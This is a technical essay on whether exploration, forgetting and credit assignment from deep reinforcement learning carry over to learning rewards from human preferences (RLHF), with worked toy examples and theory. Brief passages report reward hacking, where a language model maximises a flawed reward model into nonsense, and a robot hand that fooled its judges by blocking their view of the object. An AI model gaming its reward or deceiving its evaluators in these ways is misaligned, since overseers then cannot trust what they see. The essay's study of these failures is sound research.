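# Which open problems in deep reinforcement learning transfer to learning human values from feedback

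## What do reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback each have to solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and it has produced programs that play Atari games and Go and control simulated robots. In those cases people could define the reward in advance, as the score of a game or the distance a robot walks, but nobody can do that for much of what people want from a machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge samples of behaviour, a network learns to estimate a reward from their judgements, and the agent trains on that estimate. RLHF is best known as a method for training chatbots.

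The last step of RLHF is ordinary reinforcement learning, often with the same algorithms, so we would expect it to have the same problems. The three that matter here are exploration, catastrophic forgetting and credit assignment. Each may only slow the agent's training, or it may also make the estimate of what people want less accurate.

### A column of five squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, uses an example small enough to work out by hand. Five squares form a column, and the agent starts on one of the middle three and can move up or down. The episode ends when it enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing.

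The agent's square is the *state*, up and down are the *actions*, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent just above the goal steps down and gets a return of 1. The return is 0.9 from the centre square, which is two steps from the goal, and 0.81 from the square above that.

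Those three numbers are also *values*. The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy, here the best one, which always moves down. The same squares have lower values under a worse policy. If the agent chooses each move by tossing a coin, the centre square has a value of only about 0.38, because half the attempts end at the top and in many of the others the agent wanders before reaching the goal.

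The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average from that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V is the value of the state, and Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. For the coin-tosser in the centre, stepping down is worth about 0.60 and stepping up about 0.15, so the advantages are +0.225 and −0.225. Many training algorithms do little more than estimate advantages, then make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Under the best policy, each action is compared with the best one, so the advantage is never above zero. Moving down from the centre has an advantage of zero, and moving up, which wastes two steps, has −0.171.

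### Exploration, forgetting and credit

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore counted exploration and learning from delayed reward among the field's central issues.

*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best, because they may lead to rewards the agent has not yet found. In the small column, choosing moves by coin toss is enough. But if the column has 101 squares and the agent starts next to the worthless end, coin-tossing reaches the goal in only one attempt out of a hundred. The standard illustration in deep reinforcement learning is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb down ladders and get past a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. Random button presses almost never get that far.

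*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. It happens because a neural network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights, which new training can overwrite. A table with one entry per square would not have this problem. A network that learns one Atari game and then trains only on a second will typically play the first one badly.

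*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which past actions caused an outcome. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Go, where an agent that wins a match has to find out which of its moves led to the win.

### From judgements to a reward

The usual form of RLHF goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. Their system runs three processes side by side:

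1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of *clips* from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, trains on all the comparisons so far. Its output is the predicted reward that the agent tries to raise.

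The reward model estimates the *true reward*, the function that expresses what the person wants. Outside test settings, nobody has access to the true reward. The person compares pairs of clips and never gives a numerical reward, and the contractors in these experiments spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. The method therefore needs a way to relate a choice between two clips to the rewards within them.

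That link is a *preference model*, an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Add up the predicted rewards inside each clip to get its *partial return*, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

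With partial returns of 2 and 1, the probability under the model that the person picks the clip with more reward is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so they would pick the other clip about a quarter of the time.

Training turns this round. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the reward model adjusts its predictions until the observed choices become probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss

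$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and a tie makes both one half. In the example, a choice of the first clip costs the reward model 0.31 and a choice of the second costs 1.31, so surprising answers push harder on the network. No trial and error is involved at this stage: it is supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs.

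The formula has no discounting, so it assumes that people don't care when something good happens within the clip. It also assumes that they almost never err when one clip is far better, which overestimates how accurate tired contractors are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71.

Only the difference between partial returns counts. Clips worth 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and if all clips have the same length, a reward model can add a constant to every step without changing one prediction. Policy training is not always so indifferent. Add 1 to the reward for every move in the column of squares, and an agent that shuttles between two middle squares for ever has a return of 10, while stepping onto the goal brings 2. The best policy is now never to finish. So two reward models can fit the human choices equally well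 and still produce different behaviour. (Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to an average of zero, because the comparisons leave their level open.)

Here, a person's "human values" are whatever reward best explains the judgements that person gives. This follows Christiano and colleagues, who treat reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". The definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning of values. People approve of things that are bad for them, change their minds, and disagree with one another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among the people who judge text for language models, or between them and the researchers. Casper, Davies and colleagues also doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's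 values well. Leike and colleagues leave the question of whose judgements should count outside their scope.

### When the agent is a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes how a chatbot's task differs from that of a robot moving through a world. For the chatbot, the initial state is a prompt from a dataset. The action is the response, which ends the episode and, in the basic setting, does not affect which prompt comes next. People compare two whole responses to the same prompt, the reward model gives each response one score, and there is usually no discounting. Researchers call a problem with one action and one reward a bandit problem.

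Each token (a word or a piece of one) that a language model writes can also be treated as an action, with the text so far as its state. A response of 500 tokens is then an episode of 500 actions with a single score at the end, so credit assignment becomes a problem again. The RLOO algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, compares each one's score with the average of the others, and applies the result equally to every token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains an additional network to predict value at every token, so different tokens can get different advantages. The people who compare the responses do the same job in either case.

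The starting point differs too. The agent in the column knows nothing at first, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast body of text and writes fluently before RLHF begins. Developers want to keep that, so they charge the model for drifting away from it:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the current policy, and π_ref is the starting model. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the current policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each response is under π as under π_ref. A response that is eight times as likely adds log 8, about 2.1, to that average, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. The penalty is largest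 when the policy often produces responses that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

What the penalty does shows in the solution to this problem, which Lambert derives. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model has two equally likely responses to a prompt, with scores of 2 and 1. With β = 1, the better response ends with a probability of 0.73. With β = 0.1, its probability is nearly 1. A response that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero however high its score, so the penalty also limits how much exploration can help.

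Developers accept that limit because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything people have judged. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without the KL penalty often end up producing nonsense. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the reward model but poorly on the true reward. Lambert describes a typical training run in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. He also notes that many developers have turned the penalty off when training models to reason on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This suggests that the penalty, although applied when training the policy, mainly guards against errors in the reward model.

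### A wrong reward or a poor learner

Leike and colleagues built a research programme on reward modelling, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. In this report, a *difficulty of inference* is an obstacle to estimating the true reward from human signals, and a *difficulty of optimisation* is an obstacle to finding a policy that scores well on a given reward.

A wrong reward model and too little exploration can lead to the same behavior. Suppose a person wants the agent in the column to reach the bottom, but it keeps going to the top. The reward model may have put the reward of 1 on the wrong square, in which case the agent has learned its task perfectly. Or the reward model may be right, but the agent has never reached the bottom and so has no reason to prefer it. More exploration fixes the second problem but not the first, and if the reward model is wrong,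 a more capable learner would only go to the wrong square sooner.

The programme explicitly assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Its success is not guaranteed. If the second assumption holds, people can evaluate outcomes without knowing which actions caused them. The agent must then work out which actions mattered, so credit assignment becomes an optimisation problem. Demonstrations and judgements of single actions by their advantage leave credit assignment to the person, who must already know roughly how to do the task.

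Casper and colleagues sort the known troubles of RLHF more finely, by the step at which they arise.

- **Feedback.** People may judge carelessly, lack information, or answer a question that is too coarse. In one case from the literature, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people judging it saw only a flat picture, and it learned to put itself between them and the object. Coarse questions can mislead even attentive judges. Let one kind of action always be worth 1, and let another be worth 10 in 40% of cases, where the judge notices it, and seem worth 0 in the rest. Most comparisons favour the first kind, although on these figures the second is worth 4 on average.
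- **The reward model.** Even good feedback may be compatible with many reward functions, and the network can settle on one that goes wrong in new situations.
- **The policy.** The agent can end up with poor behaviour although the fitted reward reflects human evaluations accurately.

Problems with feedback and the reward model are problems of inference, while most problems with the policy are problems of optimisation. The survey lists exploration under the policy but has no separate entries for forgetting or credit assignment. It also marks each problem as "tractable" if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, or "fundamental" if they could not. Exploration is marked tractable, while several of the problems with reward models are marked fundamental. Of the three classic problems, then, at least exploration seems to concern only policy training.

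The same survey has a further category, *online feedback*, that complicates this result. Here people judge the agent's current behaviour throughout training, so the policy determines what they see. If the reward model overrates some feature of behaviour, the agent shows more of it, and it fills the comparisons. Once the policy stops exploring behaviour with features that the reward model underrates, people have no chance to correct the error, and their comparisons provide no evidence about whether they want those features.

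The judgements also affect the policy. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward that keeps changing as judgements come in can leave the agent exploring too little. In their robot experiments, the only setting of the learning algorithm they had to adjust was the bonus for random behaviour. With *offline feedback*, which people give before training starts, the policy can't affect the judgements. But the agent then moves on to behaviour that nobody has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

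## Is learning from preferences harder in theory than learning from a given reward?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that learns from comparisons needs no more experience than one that sees its reward. This is surprising because comparisons seem to carry less information than rewards. The rewards of two clips determine which clip is better, but they can't be recovered from knowing which is better. The people who answer the comparison questions have to do the extra work, and the amount can be very large.

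### Turning comparisons back into rewards

The proof works by reduction, which means converting a new problem into one that already has solutions. Wang and colleagues place a program, the Preference-to-Reward Interface, between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm plays an episode and asks for its reward, as it would in a game with a score, and the interface has to supply the number. It starts from a set of candidate reward functions and proceeds as follows:

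1. The agent plays one episode at random, which serves as the reference for all later comparisons.
2. When the algorithm asks about a new episode, the interface checks whether the remaining candidates roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference and nobody has to answer anything.
3. If the candidates disagree, a person compares the episode with the reference many times over. The interface takes the share of wins and works backwards through the preference model to a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 73% of the time means a difference of 1.
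4. The interface stores the result, removes every candidate that fits the stored results too badly, and returns the difference to the algorithm.

In the column of five squares, there are now two candidate reward functions. One puts the reward of 1 on the bottom square and the other puts it on the top. Every episode lasts the same number of moves, and the random episode reached neither end. When the agent first reaches the bottom, the candidates give different rewards (1 and 0), so a person has to compare the new episode with the random one. The person prefers the new episode 73% of the time, which eliminates the second candidate. When the agent later reaches the top, only the first candidate is left, so the interface returns 0 without another comparison.

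The theorem makes two assumptions about people. The first is *realisability*, which means that the true reward is among the candidates. The second is that the designer knows the *link function*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and that its slope never falls below some positive number α, so a larger difference always changes the probability of choice. The Bradley-Terry model meets this slope condition if rewards are bounded. The learning algorithm must also tolerate small errors in the rewards it receives, but this is a mild requirement because any algorithm with a guarantee can be converted into one that does.

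Under these assumptions, an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy from a given reward finds one in the same number of episodes through the interface. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where g is the error in the reward that the algorithm tolerates. The quantity d, the *eluder dimension*, counts how many times, in the worst case, a new episode can still expose a disagreement among the candidates. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. If it is a table, d is roughly the number of state-action pairs.

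The number of episodes does not appear in the formula, so an agent that practises longer does not need more judgements, but it may still need many. In Wang and colleagues' tabular example, the bound on episodes grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, while the bound on questions grows with the square of that number. In a large table, people might therefore have to answer more questions than the agent plays episodes.

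The slope α can greatly increase the number of questions needed. When one episode is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, and making it even better hardly changes the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring a difference of 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2,000 independent answers. A difference of 5 takes about 58,000, and a difference of 10 takes more than 8 million. Longer episodes allow larger differences, so the bound on questions can grow exponentially with episode length. Wang and colleagues list this as an open problem and conjecture that a more local measure of the slope would help. The clips of one or two seconds that Christiano and colleagues used avoid most of this problem.

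The answers also have to be independent, but someone who sees the same pair 2,000 times will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt about an extension in which people rank many copies of the same two episodes at once, but it applies to the basic interface too. Working RLHF systems usually take one answer per pair and rely on the network to combine evidence from similar clips.

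### The agent keeps its exploration problem

Now suppose the column has 101 squares and the agent never reaches either end. Both candidate reward functions give every episode a reward of 0, so the interface returns 0 each time without asking anyone. The agent learns nothing, just as it would if it were given the true reward.

In this sense, learning from preferences adds little to the exploration problem the algorithm already had. But the theorem guarantees performance with preferences only if the algorithm already has a guarantee with a given reward. Wang and colleagues apply it to algorithms that explore systematically by assigning optimistic values to whatever they have not yet tried. Algorithms such as PPO generally have no comparable guarantee in the large problems where people use them, so the theorem provides none for learning from preferences in those problems.

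It also matters that the interface collects feedback while the agent is learning. Developers who rely on offline feedback and have no good existing data must first gather episodes that cover all the behaviour that might matter, which is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Exploration then becomes part of the inference problem, because people never judge behaviour that is missing from the episodes.

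### When the link function is unknown

Wang and colleagues show that both conditions on the link function are necessary, using two small examples in which even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities is not enough to identify the best policy.

In one example, people choose outcome A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 90.3% of the time. The agent can have B for certain or take a gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C. Two link functions fit people's choices exactly. One is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, and the other is a straight line that becomes less steep once the difference in reward exceeds 0.3. The published proof swaps the gamble's two chances, which spoils the example by making B the better choice under both functions.

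| Link function | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Average reward of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Bent line | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

With the logistic link the agent should take B, and with the bent line it should gamble. The mistake would be cheap here, since 0.024 is about 1% of the distance between the best and the worst outcome. If the designer has the right curve but misjudges its steepness, all rewards stretch or shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. (A KL penalty would then weigh more or less against the reward, so a chatbot's policy would still shift.)

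In the second example, people never err, so they always choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between A and C is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, so again nobody can tell whether to gamble or take B, and a wrong choice loses more than in the first example. Perfectly reliable answers give only the order of the outcomes, which is enough when each action has a certain outcome but not when chance is involved. When people sometimes err, the rate of mistakes also shows how far apart the outcomes are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved the general version: with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise leave less doubt about the reward than comparisons without any noise.

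This advantage depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way assumed in the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is a guess about the link function and so indirectly a guess about how strongly people want things.

### What comparisons leave open

Even with the right link function and unlimited answers, comparisons can leave part of the reward undetermined. The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' partial returns, so comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step. If two clips of three steps have partial returns of 1 and 0, adding 0.2 to every step makes them 1.6 and 0.6, and the probability that the first is preferred stays at 0.73.

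The constant matters only if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If all episodes have the same number of steps, it adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays best. Wang and colleagues assume fixed-length episodes, so the problem does not affect their theorem.

In the column of squares, by contrast, a constant of 1 kept the agent from ever finishing, and a much smaller one would too. Suppose the constant is c and the discount factor is still 0.9. One step above the goal, finishing earns 1 + c, while moving about forever earns c + 0.9c + 0.81c and so on, which adds up to 10c. The agent does better by never finishing if c exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11, as the 0.2 in the example above does.

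A negative constant causes a different problem because it penalizes every step. An agent just below the worthless top square can exit there in one step for a return of c, or walk three steps to the goal for 0.81 + 2.71c. If c is below about −0.47, it takes the worthless exit. The error in the reward model is harmless when c is between these two limits, but the comparisons can't be used to determine whether it is.

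If people really judged clips by their total reward, comparing clips of different lengths would reveal any constant added to the reward of each step. A constant of 0.2 adds 0.6 to a three-step clip but only 0.4 to a two-step clip, so it changes the choice probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people compare fragments of every length, including a single step against nothing, unlimited answers determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. It is hard to imagine how a person would compare a single step with nothing. The rewards of steps that are impossible in the training environment also stay undetermined, and the agent may encounter those steps elsewhere.

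Some gaps do no harm. If people only compare whole episodes, the reward can move from one step to another through *potential shaping*. Give each state a number Φ, its potential, and add to the reward of each move

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

with Φ equal to zero where the episode ends. Let every episode start in the centre of the column, and give the square just above the goal a potential of 1 and all others 0. The move from the centre to that square now earns 0.9, and the last step onto the goal earns nothing. The discounted return from the centre is 0.9, exactly as before. The reward model has credited the wrong step, and yet the best policy has not changed.

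The constant is harmless for a chatbot that writes one response per prompt. People compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can even add a different constant for each prompt. This does no harm because the policy does not choose its prompts, and the ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same. However, raw scores for different prompts are not comparable.

### Preferences that no reward generates

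The discussion so far has assumed that a true reward exists and is hard to find. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward can reproduce those preferences, because A would need a higher reward than itself. Combining several people's preferences can produce the same cycle even when each person is consistent. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority of two to one prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

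In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy, called a *von Neumann winner*, always exists, although it may have to choose at random. In the cycle of three responses, it gives each response a third of the time.

Learning from preferences can be treated as a game between two players. When people care only about the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, two copies of a learning algorithm each play an episode and a person compares the results. The copy with the preferred result gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Because each copy's opponent keeps improving, the algorithm must handle a reward that changes from episode to episode. Learning from preferences is harder than learning from a given reward in this case. For small tabular problems, the bound on the number of episodes is larger by a factor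 of the number of states, and every round needs a human judgement. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary single-agent algorithm would be enough.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

Cyclic preferences completely violate the assumed model of the person. Smaller departures from the model are more common, and the theory would be of little practical use if each one ruined the inferred reward. The main results on how these departures affect the inferred reward come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behavior rather than preferences between clips. The designer assumes a model of how people act given their reward, usually that they are more likely to take better actions, and looks for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

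Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with bad news. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. There is then a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, who would most likely have produced exactly these demonstrations, and whose true reward is nevertheless very far from the inferred one. (The squared error is more than half the largest possible.)

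In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward has one unknown parameter, θ, which is near 0 if the person wants low numbers and near 1 if they want high ones. The system sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the person wants low numbers and greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the person's overall behaviour almost matches the system's model of them, but the only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues point out that the proof requires the person's errors to be exactly where the data are, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

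Their good news is a bound. With a unique best-fitting reward and a condition called strong log-concavity, the inference error is on average at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ is the inferred one. π* is how the person acts, and π̃ is how the model expects them to act. The constant c (unrelated to the one added to rewards above) measures how strong the log-concavity is. Roughly, the condition means that if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a grid of nine squares that violates this condition, where going up is best for θ from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 but not in between.

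They also bound the right-hand side for two human biases, a mistaken belief about how the environment behaves and too little concern for the future. Both bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and a discount factor of 0.90 for the person but 0.98 in the model, the second bound is 1,200, which is larger than the divergence can be.

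The experiments are more encouraging than that number. In three small grids with lava, a distant goal and a nearer, less valuable stopping place, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the game *Lunar Lander*, where the position of the landing pad was unknown, they misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the error in the model of the person was small. Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect flying towards an imitation of these people, the inferred position steadily became more accurate. However, each test had only one unknown number in the reward, and the model of the real pilots improved by moving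 directly towards their actual behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the optimistic reading. They object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because doubling a reward changes no decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite order. They also object that real data rarely single out one reward, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that, under this measure, any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed workings of the environment, however small, can lead to an inferred reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one.

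Potential shaping can add terms to a reward that can't be detected from behaviour. Suppose one square has a potential of 1,000 and the discount is 0.98. Entering the square adds 980 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000, which discounts to 980. The two cancel, so the added terms don't affect behaviour. If the same reward is used with a discount of 0.99, the later deduction counts as 990, and each visit carries a net penalty of 10. A system that assumes 0.98 can't rule out such hidden terms, which matter when someone optimises the reward at 0.99.

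The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the form of the reward leaves little room for hidden terms, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of allowed rewards, but the restricted set must then contain the true reward. A large neural network is closer to the unrestricted case, so I don't expect the reassuring results for one-parameter rewards to carry over to it automatically.

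Comparing clips avoids part of this problem. Adding up the rewards in a clip involves no planning, so it doesn't require assumptions about the discount factor or environment that could be wrong, unless people judge a clip by what they expect to happen next. The assumed link function could still be wrong.

### Predictions for the three problems

If the reduction describes real systems well, poor exploration is an optimisation problem, and an agent that explores badly with a learned reward should do about as badly with the true one. Evidence against this would be an agent that succeeds with the true reward but, when trained on a learned one, abandons behaviour people would have liked before they have judged enough of it. The interface guards against this by keeping many candidate reward functions and asking people for a judgement whenever the candidates disagree, which a system with a single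 reward model cannot do.

Wang and colleagues do not discuss forgetting, but their interface prevents it during inference because it stores every answer and checks each candidate against all of them. A reward model that keeps training on all past comparisons should therefore retain what it has learned. Forgetting should appear when a system discards old judgements or stops training on them. The theorem does not cover whether a policy keeps its skills when training moves on to something else.

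When people compare whole episodes, credit assignment should mainly be a problem for learning the policy, since the interface then returns only one number per episode. In theory, the number of judgements needed to infer the reward rises steeply as the compared behaviour gets longer. With unlimited comparisons of whole episodes, a reward model may credit the wrong steps without changing which policy is best. But real reward models learn from limited data, and if crediting the wrong steps makes the resulting policies worse, credit assignment is also a problem for inferring the reward.

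## Does poor exploration stop a system from learning what people want?

A theorem by Wang and colleagues implies that poor exploration should impair only policy training, but most working systems don't meet the theorem's conditions. In those systems, poor exploration can also harm the reward model, because people compare only what the agent happens to do.

### How agents explore

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Under an *ε-greedy* (epsilon-greedy) policy, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε, often about 0.05, it picks any action at random. This is enough when one unusual action leads to a reward, but it fails when the agent needs several in a row. Atari games allow up to 18 actions, so a particular random action comes up at a given step with a probability of 0.05/18, or 1 in 360. Five particular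 actions in a row, none of which the current policy would choose, come up about once in six trillion attempts. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), a study on the standard research collection of Atari games, reports that ε-greedy agents never performed the sequence of surfacing and then diving again.

A more directed method rewards the agent for visiting new states. The agent counts its visits N to each state and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N to the reward, so the bonus shrinks as the state becomes familiar. This would work well in the column of five squares. In an Atari game, the exact same screen almost never recurs, so nearly every count is zero and the counts don't show which states are familiar.

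Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that gives every screen a probability, and measured how much that probability rises when the model sees the screen once more. If it is ρ before and ρ′ after, the *pseudo-count* is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more viewing raises the model's probability for a screen from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is 196, because the extra viewing barely changed the model's estimate. With the settings Bellemare and colleagues used, the bonus is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.036 for a pseudo-count of 1.9 and 0.004 for one of 196. Their agent learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first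 level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most published agents had scored close to zero. However, the pseudo-count depends on the quality of the probability model, which may treat a new screen as an old one if an important change alters few pixels.

Prediction errors can also measure novelty, since a network predicts badly on inputs unlike those it has trained on. Using errors in predicting the next screen leads to the *noisy TV problem*, in which an agent rewarded for these errors will stay in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by training the network to reproduce a second network's output for the current screen. The second network has random weights that stay fixed. Its output for a given screen is therefore deterministic, so the error falls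 as the screen becomes familiar.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, agents that received only a bonus for new experiences, and never saw the game's score, consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. One run found 21. When the score was also rewarded, the best agent often found 22. Most of these experiments ran for nearly two billion frames. The bonus also rose when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, because those experiences were new, though not desirable. And once interacting with an object had become routine, an agent trained on the bonus alone had no reason to keep doing it, even if it earned points.

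Two later papers try to make the bonus more consistent across states. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses several frozen networks instead of one, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the prediction target from a normal distribution. But more sophisticated bonuses may help less than the record scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest, if they help at all. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The then-recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or the other hard games, and on easy games bonuses sometimes did worse than ε-greedy exploration. Some of the reported progress may therefore come from the learning algorithm or the amount of training.

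### What people never see

The reward model is trained on comparisons between clips, so the comparisons constrain its predictions only for behaviour that appears in those clips. Suppose an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* never reaches the key. No clip contains any points, so a synthetic oracle, a program that answers from the game's true score, labels every pair a tie. A reward model that predicts zero everywhere fits these ties as well as possible, but so does one that predicts zero everywhere except +10 or −10 for picking up the key. The reward that the network predicts for the key therefore depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

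As in the column of 101 squares, the agent would have failed even with the true reward, so this failure alone is not evidence that inferring the reward is hard. Games where the agent could have succeeded provide better evidence. *Pong* is easy to explore, yet when Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the beginning of training, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played very long rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward, and the same method learned the game well when comparisons continued throughout training.

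### Nine Atari games, with and without demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this lack of coverage by having an expert play first. They used six games from Christiano and colleagues and added *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* because these are hard to explore. The agent was a version of deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network estimates the value of every action. Its ε-greedy policy took a random action with probability ε, which fell from 0.1 to 0.01 within the first 100,000 of 50 million training steps, so the agent hardly explored at random after that.

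On the full schedule the agent received 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a declining rate. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Each label compared two clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds of play. All the clips together contained at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups:

- **Imitation:** the agent learns only from the expert's games.
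- **Preferences alone:** the agent starts from nothing and learns from comparisons.
- **Demonstrations and preferences:** the agent first imitates the expert, then trains on a reward model fitted to comparisons, while an extra training term keeps favouring the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.
- **Automatic labels:** as above, but the system also pairs early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marks the expert's clip as better, which adds up to 1,000 labels without anyone's help.

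A synthetic oracle answered most of the comparisons. Human contractors replaced it in some runs with demonstrations and preferences.

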